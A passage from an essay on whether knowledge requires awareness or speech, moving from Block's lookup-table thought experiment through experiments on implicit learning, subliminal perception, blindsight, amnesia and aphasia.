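Block imagined a machine that does far less than Searle's man, who at least follows a program. There are finitely many strings of sentences that two people could type to each other in an hour, and a huge team of programmers picks out those in which everything the second person types makes sense. To keep the personality consistent, they might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored string that begins with it and prints the next sentence. When the person replies, it finds a string that begins with all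 three sentences so far and prints the fourth, and so on.

This machine could talk sensibly for an hour about anything. According to Block, it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly but need not understand chess. So intelligence depends on how behaviour comes about, not only on the capacity to behave intelligently.

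An obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block supposes that there are about 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that behaviourists were offering a definition of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Some AI researchers would amend the definition of intelligence to the capacity to respond sensibly without searching through impossibly many alternatives. Block rightly replies that this gives up behaviourism, because it imposes a condition on what happens inside the system.

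Another objection is that Block is prejudiced in favour of minds that work like ours. He agrees that it would be prejudice to call Martians stupid just because they processed information differently from us, but he objects to the table because it does hardly any processing. He admits he can't say exactly how much is needed, though he suspects it involves general principles of learning and problem-solving.

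Functionalists can accept the verdict on the lookup table more easily than Searle's verdict on the room. If a woman knows that the shop is shut, one state explains why she stays at home, why she tells her neighbour not to bother and why she concludes that it is Sunday. The table has a separate entry for each such remark, and changing one entry would leave the others as they were. Dennett and Newell have more to explain, because we could predict the table's replies very well by treating it as Aunt Bertha, with her knowledge and wishes. If successful prediction were all that mattered, the table would know what she knows. They could say that the knowledge we are relying on is really the programmers', but then they too would have to consider where the replies come from.

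### What a system without speech would need

None of these theories requires a knower to talk. Armstrong and Dretske require an inner state that depends reliably on the fact and amounts to a belief, which for Dretske means that it can also be wrong. A functionalist requires this state to work together with others, which is the most useful thing to look for in a creature that cannot tell us what it understands. The pupil can speak but fails this test, because what he has stored leads only to a recitation.

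We could test the pigeon by changing something else it knows. Suppose it has learnt to peck the red key for grain and the green key for peas. Away from the keys, the experimenter then gives it grain that makes it ill. If the bird pecks green the next time it sees both keys, before it could learn that pecking red now has a bad result, it has probably combined what it knew about the red key with what it has just learnt about grain. If it keeps pecking red, the colour may have become just a trigger for pecking.

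Block's machine shows that passing such tests could never *prove* that a creature understands, because a big enough table of stored responses would pass them all. The size of the table is irrelevant to his argument but very important to an experimenter. If a task involves twenty features, each present or absent, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million. A bird that has met a few hundred of these and does well on a random sample of the rest is very probably using something more general than a separate stored response to each combination.

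A functionalist would take this as good evidence that the bird understands the task, and would say the same of a robot that did equally well for the same sort of reason. Searle would treat the bird and the robot differently, because he thought that animals' brains, like ours, produce real understanding, and that a program could not produce it just by running, however well the robot performed.

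## Experiments on adults who can do more than they can say

Adults can usually say what they know, so psychologists can look for gaps between what they say and what they do. A person might not notice the cue that guides her, might notice the cue but not know the rule that connects it with the right response, or might not notice that she is responding at all. Experimenters have claimed to find all three, but some of the claims have held up much better than others.

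### A twitch too small to notice

The best-known experiment on people who did not notice their own responses measured thumb twitches, and Skinner drew on it in his account of awareness. In *Escape and Avoidance Conditioning in Human Subjects* (1959), Hefferline, Keenan and Harford sat each participant in a reclining chair with electrodes on the left hand and music playing through earphones. An experimenter watched a meter that showed the activity of a thumb muscle and picked out a size of twitch that was too small to see and occurred no more than once every minute or two. After counting these twitches for ten minutes, he added a loud hum to the music. From then on, whenever the meter showed a twitch of that size, he pressed a key that stopped the hum for 15 seconds or, if the hum was already off, delayed its return by 15 seconds.

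Twenty-four adults took part, but half of the records were useless because the equipment failed, the signal was too noisy or the participant would not sit still. The other twelve formed four groups of three, which followed the same procedure but had different information.

| Group | What the experimenters told them | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The study is about noise and bodily tension, and they need only listen | All three twitched more and more often |
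| 2 | A response too small to see controls the noise, and they should find it | All three twitched more often, though two soon gave up looking |
| 3 | The response is a tiny twitch of the left thumb | One twitched more often; the other two did not |
| 4 | The same as group 3, with a meter showing their own twitches for the first half-hour | All three stopped the noise far more often than anyone else, even after the meter had gone |

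The people in group 1 believed that they had no control over the noise, and they seemed astounded to learn that they had controlled it. The third member of group 2 thought he had discovered how to control it by making slight rowing movements with both hands, wriggling his ankles, moving his jaw to the left, breathing out and waiting. The rowing may well have included the twitch, but he did not know which part of the routine mattered.

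The members of group 3 knew that a small twitch would stop the noise, but they could not use this knowledge, much like the pupil with his formula. Two of them made so many deliberate twitches, all too big, that there was little chance for small ones to occur. The third apparently misunderstood the instructions and spent his time slowly pressing an imaginary button, which may have kept his hand still enough for the small twitch to occur.

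The experiment had only twelve subjects and no control group that heard the same bursts of noise regardless of what their thumbs did. So we can't rule out that the hum made people tense and that tense people twitch more. The experimenter also judged the twitches by eye, knowing what he hoped to find. But group 1's surprise is hard to explain away. They held a definite, false belief about who was controlling the noise, so they weren't merely reluctant to claim that they had noticed something.

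Hefferline and Perera (1963), in *Proprioceptive Discrimination of a Covert Operant without Its Observation by the Subject*, tried to turn such a twitch into a signal. They trained eight people and published one man's record in detail. His left thumb and a muscle he would use to press a key with his right index finger each twitched about once every six seconds. They played a tone whenever they saw his thumb twitch, told him to press the key when he heard the tone, and paid him two cents for each press that scored. In later sessions they delayed the tone by up to two seconds to see whether the finger muscle would respond to the twitch alone. If two movements each happen at random every six seconds on average, one will follow the other within two seconds about 28% of the time. With training, the finger muscle followed the thumb twitch much more often than it had before.

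Next they made the tone fainter with each presentation, until it was gone after twenty. The man complained that it was getting hard to hear, and they told him to keep responding to the tones he did hear. He kept pressing the key when his thumb twitched. When they questioned him at the end, he said he "still heard it". After they brought the real tone back, he often pressed before they could play it, and he said he sometimes heard it twice in quick succession.

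He had been earning money by pressing, so he may have been justifying himself when he said this. If he was telling the truth, he was aware of his twitches in some sense, because he noticed something each time and took it for a sound. He could report an event reliably while being wrong about what it was. On Dretske's definition, his key presses carried information about his thumb and none about a tone, since there was no tone.

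It is less clear that anyone in these experiments *knew* anything by learning the twitch. The people in group 1 could not have twitched on request or used the twitch for any other purpose. A functionalist would look for abilities like these before speaking of knowledge, and Stanley and Williamson would point out that the participants did not twitch intentionally. The thumb experiments are good evidence that people can learn to do something without noticing what they have learnt, but these people learnt something closer to a reflex than to a skill.

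### Running a sugar factory

Managing a factory is a better candidate for know-how. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people control simple systems simulated on a computer. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, describe one of them, a sugar factory, in full. The manager chooses how many workers to employ, from 100 to 1,200, and tries to keep output at 9,000 tons. If W is the number of workers in hundreds and P is the output in thousands of tons, then

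Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁

where Pₜ₋₁ is the previous output, and output always stays between 1,000 and 12,000 tons. The rule is short but confusing to live with. Suppose output is 6,000 tons and the manager hires 900 workers. Output jumps to 12,000 tons, because 2 × 9 − 6 = 12. If she keeps the same 900 workers, it falls back to 6,000, then jumps to 12,000 again, and so on. To make things harder, on about two-thirds of the turns the program also moves the output up or down by 1,000 tons.

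Practice made people better at controlling such systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Ryle would have expected both results. But instruction did improve control when people also had to talk aloud as they worked. Talking aloud without instruction did not help. So people could use what they had been taught, but they needed something to make them apply it, and talking seems to have done this.

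Berry and Broadbent also found that the people who controlled the systems best tended to answer the questions worst. Some psychologists took this as a sign of two ways of learning that interfere with each other, one conscious and reportable and the other not. Buchner and colleagues, including Berry, found a simpler explanation. There are 144 combinations of present output and workforce. A good manager soon reaches the target and stays near it, so she sees only a few of them, while a bad manager sees many more. A typical question asked what would happen next with an output of 6,000 tons and a new workforce of 900, and a good manager may never have been in that position.

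They tested this with 38 students in Bonn, who played two rounds of 30 turns and met about 20 different combinations per round on average. As predicted, students who spent more time on target had met fewer combinations, and those who had met more combinations answered more questions correctly. Scores were still low, averaging about two and a half right out of each set of six questions, compared with at most one and a half from blind guessing. The explanation also does not work for everyone, because a person who learns nothing will do badly at both tasks and a person who works out the equation will do well at both.

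The sugar factory experiment therefore does not establish that good managers were unable to say what they knew, although it first seemed to. They may have known many particular things, such as that 900 workers keep output steady when it is already at 9,000 tons, and they might have said so if asked. The questionnaire covered the whole system, but they had learnt about only one part of it. Their inability to answer it still counts against the view that controlling a system requires a theory of it.

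### Better questions at the card table

A similar problem affected a famous 1997 experiment in which Antoine Bechara and his colleagues at the University of Iowa asked people to gamble with four decks of cards. Two decks made money in the long run and two lost it, but even a good deck sometimes produced a loss, so it took a while to tell them apart. *Unconscious knowledge of rewards guides instrumental behaviors via conscious judgments* (Jurchiș, 2022) recounts that after 20 turns, and then after every ten, the experimenters asked the players what they understood. Players began to favour the good decks before they could say which ones were good. Bechara's group suggested that bodily signals, which they measured through tiny changes in how well the skin conducts electricity, were guiding players toward the good decks before they knew what to do.

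The original questions were open, so players decided how much to say. A player who answered "I'm not sure yet" might still have had a good idea of which deck she would rather keep. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, repeated the game with a structured questionnaire. According to Stocco and Fum (2007), players could report relevant knowledge earlier than Bechara's group had claimed, and those who had more of it played better.

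Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that Maia and McClelland had repeated only part of the experiment, without the brain-damaged patients and without measuring skin conductance. That is a fair defence of the idea that bodily signals influence choices. It gives much less support to the claim that healthy players choose well before they know anything they could report, because that claim rested on the questions players were asked. Detailed questions may make people think harder about the decks, and so create some of the knowledge they are supposed to measure. But this gives us no reason to believe that the players in 1997 lacked such knowledge, since they never had a proper chance to express it.

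### Caution and sensitivity

Even when the questions are very precise, people differ in how sure they want to be before they say yes. This matters most in experiments on perception, where there are two common ways to find out whether someone was aware of a picture or a flash. The experimenter can ask whether she saw it, or have her choose between alternatives and check whether she does better than chance. Psychologists call the level above which she says she sees something the subjective threshold, and the level above which she chooses better than chance the objective threshold. *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than a century of disagreement about which to use. In the late nineteenth century, Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow had people compare two pressures on a finger and rate their awareness from 0 to 3. The subjects judged better than chance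 even when they reported no awareness. Charles Eriksen later objected that such a report may reflect a person's standards for saying yes and be poor evidence of her experience.

Signal detection theory makes the objection exact. Suppose that on every trial an observer gets some amount of internal evidence that there was a flash. The amount varies at random, and it is higher on average when there really was a flash. She says "seen" whenever it exceeds some level that she has settled on. Her *sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. We can calculate it from her hit rate (how often she says "seen" when there was a flash) and her false-alarm rate (how often she says it when there was none):

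d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into the corresponding point on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0. A cautious observer with 10% hits and 4% false alarms has a d′ of −1.28 − (−1.75), or about 0.47. A neutral observer with 60% hits and 40% false alarms has a d′ of 0.253 − (−0.253), or about 0.51. We can also work out how well each would do at saying which of two intervals contained the flash, a task in which caution makes no difference.

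| Observer | Says "seen" when there is a flash | Says "seen" when there is none | d′ | Expected score with two intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | 4% | 0.47 | 63% |
| Neutral | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 64% |

The cautious observer and the neutral observer are almost equally good at detecting flashes. When there is a flash, the cautious one says "not seen" nine times out of ten, and then picks the right interval 63% of the time. An experimenter might conclude from these results that she perceives flashes without awareness. He would not conclude this about the neutral observer, although the two differ mainly in how much evidence they require before saying yes.

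The calculation shows that we would get the same figures if the cautious observer had faint experiences of the flashes she denied seeing and was reluctant to mention them. It doesn't prove that she had those experiences, because the theory describes only her evidence and the standard she applies to it. She may say "seen" only when she experiences a flash, while weaker evidence improves her choices without producing an experience.

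Many experimenters responded by adopting the objective threshold, which counts anyone who can discriminate a stimulus better than chance as aware of it. This removes the problem of caution, but as Jimenez and colleagues explain, the correct choices may themselves result from unconscious perception. The definition also rules out blindsight, and it seems too hasty to settle by definition whether blindsight is possible.

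In one method meant to avoid both difficulties, people make two perceptual judgements and then say which is more likely to be right, so they never have to decide whether they are sure enough to say "seen". An experiment using this method found no unconscious perception, since whenever people judged better than chance, they could also tell which judgement to trust. A critic can reply that someone may feel more confident in one judgement because she noticed *something*, without noticing the feature she had to judge.

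Other experimenters look for unconscious effects that differ in kind from conscious ones. In one experiment, a picture that people had rated invisible influenced only their faster responses to the next picture, at around 550 milliseconds, while a visible one also influenced slower responses, at around 700. This suggests two different processes, though a faint conscious impression might also fade sooner than a strong one. Jimenez and colleagues also describe an experiment that collected both reports and choices on every trial. The two gave similar values when the researchers converted them to d′. So people's caution in reporting what they see may account for much of the gap between the thresholds, at least in experiments like this one.

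### Rewards for cues that nobody saw

In 2008 Mathias Pessiglione and his colleagues reported that people could learn to seek rewards through unconscious perception. If so, unconscious perception would matter a good deal more for the theory of knowledge. The researchers flashed one of two symbols between *masks*, patterns shown just before and after a stimulus to keep it from awareness. Pressing a key won money after one symbol and lost money after the other, and not pressing had no effect. People learned to press after the winning symbol, although they apparently could not see which was which.

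Later attempts to reproduce the effect failed. *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans* (Skora, Yeomans and colleagues, 2021) used a more sensitive version of the task and found evidence that people had *not* learned. A second experiment, which hid the symbols differently and shortened the delay before the reward, gave the same result. *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2023) reports a registered replication, in which the researchers committed in advance to the original design and to their main analyses. *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding* (Skora, Scott and Jocham, 2024) reports that the original effect did not reappear in any of the later studies.

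The 2024 experiment also tested a weaker claim, that people might need awareness to learn what a symbol means but not to act on what they have learned. The experimenters first shortened the display for each participant until the participant reported, on six trials in a row, only guessing whether the symbol was symmetrical. The experimenters counted even a hunch as awareness. In one condition, participants then learned about two masked symbols. In the other, they learned about two clearly visible symbols, which the experimenters masked afterwards. The experimenters calculated d′ by counting presses after the winning symbol as hits and presses after the losing symbol as false alarms.

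With visible symbols, d′ averaged 2.90, which is excellent. With masked symbols it was 0.03, and the data were about 17 times more probable if nobody had learned anything than if people had learned in the way the experimenters assumed they would. Even among people who had already learned the visible symbols, d′ was −0.26 once the symbols were masked, which did not differ reliably from zero. They knew which symbol paid, but a symbol they could not see did not prompt them to use that knowledge.

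The way the experimenters selected trials may have exaggerated this failure. They discarded trials on which a person judged the symbol's symmetry correctly and confidently, but kept those on which the person was confident and wrong. Each pair contained one symmetrical and one asymmetrical symbol, so someone who mistook one for the other would tend to make the wrong response too. Such mistakes could cancel out a little unconscious success, but they could hardly account for a fall from 2.90 to around zero.

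Habits seemed a more promising place to look, since people often think of them as automatic. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, tested 100 people and analysed the results of 75. Participants learned to take or pass on pictures of ice cream paired with four symbols, seeing each symbol about a hundred times, until they were right on 98 or 99% of trials. Then the experimenters changed which ice cream earned points, so the habitual response stayed right for two symbols and became wrong for the other two.

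When the symbols were visible, people responded correctly 86% of the time if the right response agreed with the habit. If it didn't, they were right only 67% of the time for symbols they now had to pass on and 54% for those they now had to take, so the habit was clearly interfering. With masked symbols, it made no difference whether the right response agreed with the habit. People were right 46% and 44% of the time when they should have taken the ice cream, and 56% in both cases when they should have passed, because they had a slight general tendency to pass. But this habit was formed in an hour in a laboratory, and an unseen cue might still trigger a much stronger, older one, such as that of a driver who has braked at red lights for thirty years.

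As Jurchiș notes, a mask may reduce the amount of information that reaches the brain as well as keep a symbol out of consciousness. People might then fail to learn because the signal is poor, and consciousness might have nothing to do with it. Skora and colleagues accept that people can learn simpler things about masked stimuli, such as that a certain sight goes with a certain sound, so some information gets through. But choosing an action for its reward may require a better signal than that. These experiments give us good reason to stop citing subliminal reward learning as a case of unconscious knowledge, but they do not prove that the lack of conscious experience caused the failure to learn.

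### Were the unaware people really unaware?

When experimenters find that people are affected by something they say they did not perceive, they have to show that those people really were unaware of it. They often run a separate test of awareness and exclude anyone who does well on it, but these tests are often unreliable. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from error. In *Kelley's Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes*, Lee, Berry and Shanks (2024) cite reliabilities of around 0.5 for studies of unconscious memory, which means that about half of the variation is error.

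Suppose a group averages 60% on a test where chance is 50%, and the test's reliability is 0.5. The experimenter keeps only the people who scored exactly 50% and calls them unaware. Some of them will have had bad luck, and the best estimate of their true ability is 55%, halfway between their score and the group's average. So they can probably see a little, which may explain any influence the hidden picture has on their behaviour.

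Lee and colleagues show that a related mistake affects research on memory. In a common design, people study some words and later try to pick them out from a list that also contains new ones. The experimenter then compares the old words that a person wrongly calls new with the new words that she correctly calls new. Because she gave the same answer to both, any difference in her brain's response to them seems to reveal a memory she is not conscious of. But old words are more familiar on average, so the ones she calls new will still tend to be more familiar than the words that really are new, even though her answer is the same. To illustrate the problem, they simulated two groups with average true scores of 40 and 60 and selected from each the people whose measured scores were between 48 and 52. The true scores of the people selected still averaged about 45 in the first group and 55 in the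 second.

The usual statistics can easily miss people who were aware. Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing power for detecting awareness*, point out that the standard t-test estimates the average for a whole population, when the experimenter needs to know whether anyone in *this* group could see. If everyone were guessing, their scores would vary by a known amount, as coin tosses do. Imagine 20 people who each make 100 choices and average 53%. A group of guessers would be very unlikely to do so well, because 53% is 2.7 standard errors above chance. But if the individual scores had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the result would not reach the usual level of significance on a t-test. A few people who saw the pictures clearly would increase the spread as well as the average, and the larger spread would make them harder for the t-test to detect.

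The new method also detects groups in which some people score well above chance and others well below it, for instance because they mixed up the buttons. Their scores cancel out in the average, but anyone who is consistently wrong must have picked up some information. Lublinsky and colleagues applied their tests and three common ones to 79 effects from 15 papers on unconscious processing. All the tests gave the same result for 61 of the effects. For six, only the new tests showed above-chance performance. These results cast doubt on some published findings but do not discredit the field. The correction also assumes that above-chance choices are a sign of awareness, which defenders of the subjective threshold deny.

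### Noticing a pattern

Experimenters don't need masks if people can see every item but don't notice the pattern. In 1961 the psychologist Donald Hebb read people strings of nine digits to repeat back immediately, and kept reusing one string without telling them. Their memory for it gradually improved, and later researchers reported that this happened whether or not people noticed the repetition. In *Revisiting Hebb*, Musfeld and Oberauer (2026) argue that the learning appeared gradual and independent of awareness because of how researchers had analysed the data.

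If each person learns the string quickly but they start at different times, the group's average will rise gradually, as though everyone were learning slowly. Musfeld and Oberauer examined individuals in two large experiments, each with about 300 people. One used strings of nine consonants and the other used arrays of six coloured squares. Many people never improved. The others typically made no progress for a while and then improved fast.

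They also re-analysed three earlier studies that had found no effect of awareness. The original analyses had let the estimated starting points for repeated and new lists differ, though nobody can have an advantage with a repeated list the first time it appears. When the starting points were set equal, the same data strongly favoured the view that people who noticed the repetition learned more. In their own experiments, they asked participants after each trial whether the list was new or repeated. Everyone who both learned the repeated list and came to recognise it recognised it before they started to improve, or at about the same time.

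In one exception to the general pattern, people who said at the end that they had not noticed any repetition of the consonants still improved very slightly, though those who had not noticed it in the coloured squares did not. Perhaps some of those who improved had noticed and forgotten, or did not think it worth mentioning. Musfeld and Oberauer also propose that every list leaves a trace in memory, and that rapid learning begins when a new presentation reminds the person of an old one. If that is right, awareness of a pattern can depend on information stored earlier, because a person could not recognise a repeated list without some trace of it, though that trace hardly amounts to knowing that the list repeats.

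Jurchiș's own experiment gives more support to unconscious learning. He used two artificial grammars, complicated sets of rules for stringing letters together. VVTRVM follows one and VVTRXM the other. His 211 participants memorised strings and then picked out the one they had just seen from a pair. They got a reward for a right answer only if the string followed one particular grammar, and he did not tell them this. Later he showed them pairs of new strings and asked which was more likely to bring a reward. After each choice they said whether it was based on a guess, an intuition, a feeling of familiarity, a rule or a memory.

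People chose well even when they claimed no knowledge of the grammar, but only if they had a feeling about the answer. When they said they were guessing, there was no sign that the grammar helped them. Jurchiș concludes that unconscious knowledge of the rules can guide choices only through a conscious judgement about the particular string. The objection to the sugar factory applies here too, since a person may have noticed that strings with an X near the end tend to be rewarded without thinking of this as a rule. Whether people report a "guess" or an "intuition" also depends on how cautious they are. But the strings were new, so people had to go beyond anything they had memorised, and it is quite believable that they could do this without being able to explain how.

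This is the best supported gap between performance and speech in healthy adults that plausibly involves knowledge. A participant with a strong feeling about a string can say which string will pay, and she may well know it, but she cannot give her grounds. She is like Polanyi's witness, whose knowledge of how he recognises a face is tacit. Her case is a problem for a strict verbal account, on which a knower must be able to justify what she says, but not for the view that knowledge requires consciousness, because the judgement that guides her is conscious. Radford's Albert, who was right about the date and thought he was guessing, would have been a harder case for that view, but Jurchiș found no good evidence of anyone like him.

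## Patients who show knowledge without awareness or speech

Radford's Albert was right while he thought he was guessing. Such people are easier to find among patients with brain damage than among healthy volunteers. Brain damage can also leave someone able to improve at a task she does not remember, calculate after losing most of her language, or follow a spoken instruction without moving. Each of these abilities may or may not be knowledge.

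### Blindsight

In the first report of blindsight, patients could move their eyes on command towards a light in the blind part of their visual field. They said they had not been aware of the light and thought they had been right by chance. *Behavioral Consequences and Cortical Reorganization in Homonymous Hemianopia* also describes a later repetition of the experiment, in which patients did no better than chance when asked whether there had been a light but still moved their eyes towards it.

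Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues tested a man known as D.B. His eye movements matched the position of a flash only weakly, but he reached for it with a finger much more accurately, especially if it was large. He could also tell an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* suggests that which abilities survive matters less than the fact that they can occur without experience. For a theory of knowledge, however, what a patient can do with the information matters a great deal.

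In 2021 the philosopher Ian Phillips argued that D.B. and patients like him do see consciously. He said their sight is severely degraded and unlike normal sight, and they deny seeing anything because they are cautious about saying yes. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues had already found some support for this idea in *Seeing without Seeing?* (2008). Their patient, G.R., behaved like other blindsight patients in two experiments. In a third, G.R. could grade the experience instead of just saying whether there was one, and the results suggested that the correct answers depended on faint conscious vision.

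Under signal detection theory, the cautious observer with a d′ of 0.47 should pick the right one of two intervals 63% of the time. If she is right 80% of the time, her sensitivity in that task is √2 × z(0.8), or about 1.19, and caution can't explain the difference. *The nature of blindsight* reports a difference in this direction in patients. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (Yoshida and Isa, 2015) reports the same pattern in two macaques with damage to the visual cortex on one side. The monkeys showed no such difference when they saw very faint stimuli on their unaffected side, so blindsight does not seem to be the same as faint normal vision.

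Phillips held that patients' standards for saying yes are unstable as well as strict. An unstable standard would lower d′ for yes-or-no answers but not for choices between two intervals, where the observer only has to compare one with the other. If the standard varied from trial to trial as much as the evidence does, measured d′ for yes-or-no answers would fall by about 30%. Instability could therefore explain some of the gap in d′ between the two tasks, but a large gap would require a very unstable standard.

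Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau replied that Phillips's account fits some of the studies but not all the main findings together. They accept that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli, but emphasize that awareness is impaired much more than sensitivity. For example, when researchers match a patient's performance on the two sides, he reports awareness on the sighted side but not on the blind one. Michel and Lau add that a strict standard may be part of perception itself. A patient may say "no" because his visual system sets a high standard and nothing appears to him, rather than because he is reluctant to mention what does. That seems possible, and nobody has a good way to tell these two explanations apart from the answers alone.

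Who is right may not matter much to the dispute about knowledge. If Phillips is right, D.B. has poor conscious sight, and his successes do not show that anyone can know something unconsciously. Smithies can easily accept this. On The Brains Blog he distinguishes type 1 blindsight, in which patients report no experience, from type 2, in which they report a strange or degraded one. His argument concerns only type 1, and he allows that type 2 patients may have weak justification for their beliefs.

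If Michel and Lau are right, we still have to decide whether a correct guess made only when prompted is knowledge. The best evidence that it isn't comes from G.Y., another much-studied patient. In one test, he had to give the opposite of what the stimulus showed, as if saying "right" to an arrow that pointed left. He could do the ordinary version of the task without awareness, but he performed at chance on the reversed one. Someone who knows that an arrow points left can easily say "right" when the rules require it. G.Y. could apparently use the information for one kind of response but not another, so a functionalist would hesitate to call it knowledge. Berger's patient, who walked round obstacles he said he could not see, is a better candidate, because he used the information for his own purpose, without being asked to guess.

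### Amnesia and the star in the mirror

After surgery on both temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, the patient known as H.M. forgot events soon after they happened. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he watched it in a mirror and could not see his arm directly. He improved over three days, although each day he neither remembered the task nor found it familiar. Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking, can leave similar abilities intact. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* describes nine patients who learnt to keep a stylus on a target rotating on a turntable at 45 revolutions a minute.

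Many neuroscientists concluded that the brain keeps skills, or procedural knowledge, separate from declarative knowledge, which people can put into words. This looks like Ryle's distinction between know-how and knowledge of facts, and H.M. seems to have had only the know-how.

Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, object that someone told H.M. what to do at the start of every session. He used those facts and then forgot that he had used them. They cite an experiment by Shumita Roy and Norman Park, who gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools that nobody could work out how to use without an explanation. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only when someone explained the tools again each day. Stanley and Krakauer say that someone who constantly had to be told what a racket was, or what the point of the game was, would not have the skill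 of playing tennis.

They hold that a skill combines knowledge of what to do with "motor acuity", the ability to make a chosen movement smoothly and precisely. They say H.M. improved only in acuity, and they compare this to getting better at judging the slant of a line, which they don't regard as knowledge. Healthy people can adapt to a distortion like the mirror's even against their intentions, whereas people exercise a skill at will. Aristotle observed that someone with a skill can make mistakes on purpose, and Ryle gave the example of a clown who trips exactly when he means to.

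Stanley and Krakauer are right that H.M.'s case does not show that someone can have a whole skill without knowing any facts about it. But the instructions do not explain why he traced the star better on the third day than on the first, since he presumably heard much the same ones on both days. So he had kept something besides the facts he was told, and it helped him with a task he was doing deliberately. Suppose an amnesic pianist had to be told every morning what a piano was for, and then played beautifully. Most people would say she had kept her skill and forgotten a fact she needed to use it. Stanley and Krakauer could answer that she must remember many other facts, such as which keys to press. Van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, trace the difficulty to an assumption that knowledge and skill are separate kinds of thing.

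H.M.'s case is compatible with the view that knowledge requires consciousness, because he was awake and watching the pencil, and lacked only a memory of having practised.

Stanley and Krakauer also argue against the verbal account. A boxer who is good at fighting left-handers may be unable to describe how he does it, but he can demonstrate and say, "This is how you fight a southpaw." If that counts as putting his knowledge into words, almost all human knowledge passes the test. If it doesn't, the test is too strict. Someone who sees the edge of a mysterious object knows that *this object* is partly hidden, but she too may be unable to say so without "this". The argument works well against denying knowledge to the boxer, but it has less force against denying it to a pigeon, because a pigeon can't even say "this".

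### Reasoning after the loss of language

Aphasia is a loss of language through brain damage, often from a stroke. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men, S.A., S.O. and P.R., who had severe aphasia and extensive damage to the left side of the brain. None of them could form a new sentence. When they heard "The man killed the lion", they could not reliably choose the matching picture over one in which the lion killed the man. Yet they understood that the order of the numbers matters in subtraction, as in 59 − 13 and 13 − 59.

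| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming pictures aloud (out of 60) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Matching spoken sentences to pictures (out of 100; guessing gives about 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Matching spoken words to pictures (out of 66; guessing gives about 17) | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Subtraction with the larger number first or second (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Division with the larger number first or second (out of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
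| Calculations with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

When the researchers asked S.O. for numbers that kept growing but stayed below a limit, he wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995, 2.997 and 2.999, and then began adding more nines. Adams (2020) mentions in *Global aphasia and the language of thought* that P.R. could solve 50 − ((4 + 7) × 4). The answer is 6, but anyone who ignored the brackets and worked from left to right would get 212. These men can use rules that they could not possibly recite, the reverse of the pupil who knows the quadratic formula only by rote.

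Adams describes other reasoning tests that Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal had earlier given S.A., a retired police officer. In one, he had to point to the likely cause of an event, such as a car hitting a tree, for which the choices were an alcoholic drink, a helicopter and an axe. He scored at the 84th percentile for arranging pictures into a sensible story. To see whether he understood false beliefs, the researchers showed him a container with something unexpected in it, such as a pillbox full of buttons, and asked what another person would think was inside. He made some mistakes but did well above chance. Another patient, M.R., answered all five such questions correctly.

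The questions about beliefs relied on cards with the words "think" and "really", so the test was not free of language. S.A. had learnt to use the cards by guessing how many balls were in a bag and then counting them. *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning* reports better evidence from P.H., who had also lost most of his grammar. He was almost perfect on a non-verbal test of what one person believes about another person's belief. Davidson claimed that only a creature with a language has the concept of belief. His claim is consistent with these results only if having once had a language is enough.

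Brain scans of healthy people also suggest that thought can occur without language. Researchers find a person's language areas by comparing her brain activity when she understands sentences with her activity in a similar task without language. Then they check whether those areas respond during other tasks. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) report in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that the areas respond strongly to speech, writing and signing, but not to arithmetic or to thinking about other people's minds, which involve different networks. They conclude that no form of thought tested so far requires language, at least in mature brains.

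Kean and colleagues (2026) extended this work to logic by scanning healthy adults and testing people with severe aphasia. Two patients who had had strokes played logic games designed to involve no language, according to MIT's *Separating logic and language*. In the scans, working out a rule from examples engaged a network that people use for many demanding tasks. The preprint, *Evidence from Formal Logical Reasoning*, reports that drawing a conclusion from premises engaged other areas, which were not language areas either.

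The scans alone could not settle the matter, because a brain area may be active during a task that does not depend on it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* found that language areas respond when healthy people interpret events without words, but that S.A. and P.R., whose language areas had extensive damage, could still interpret them.

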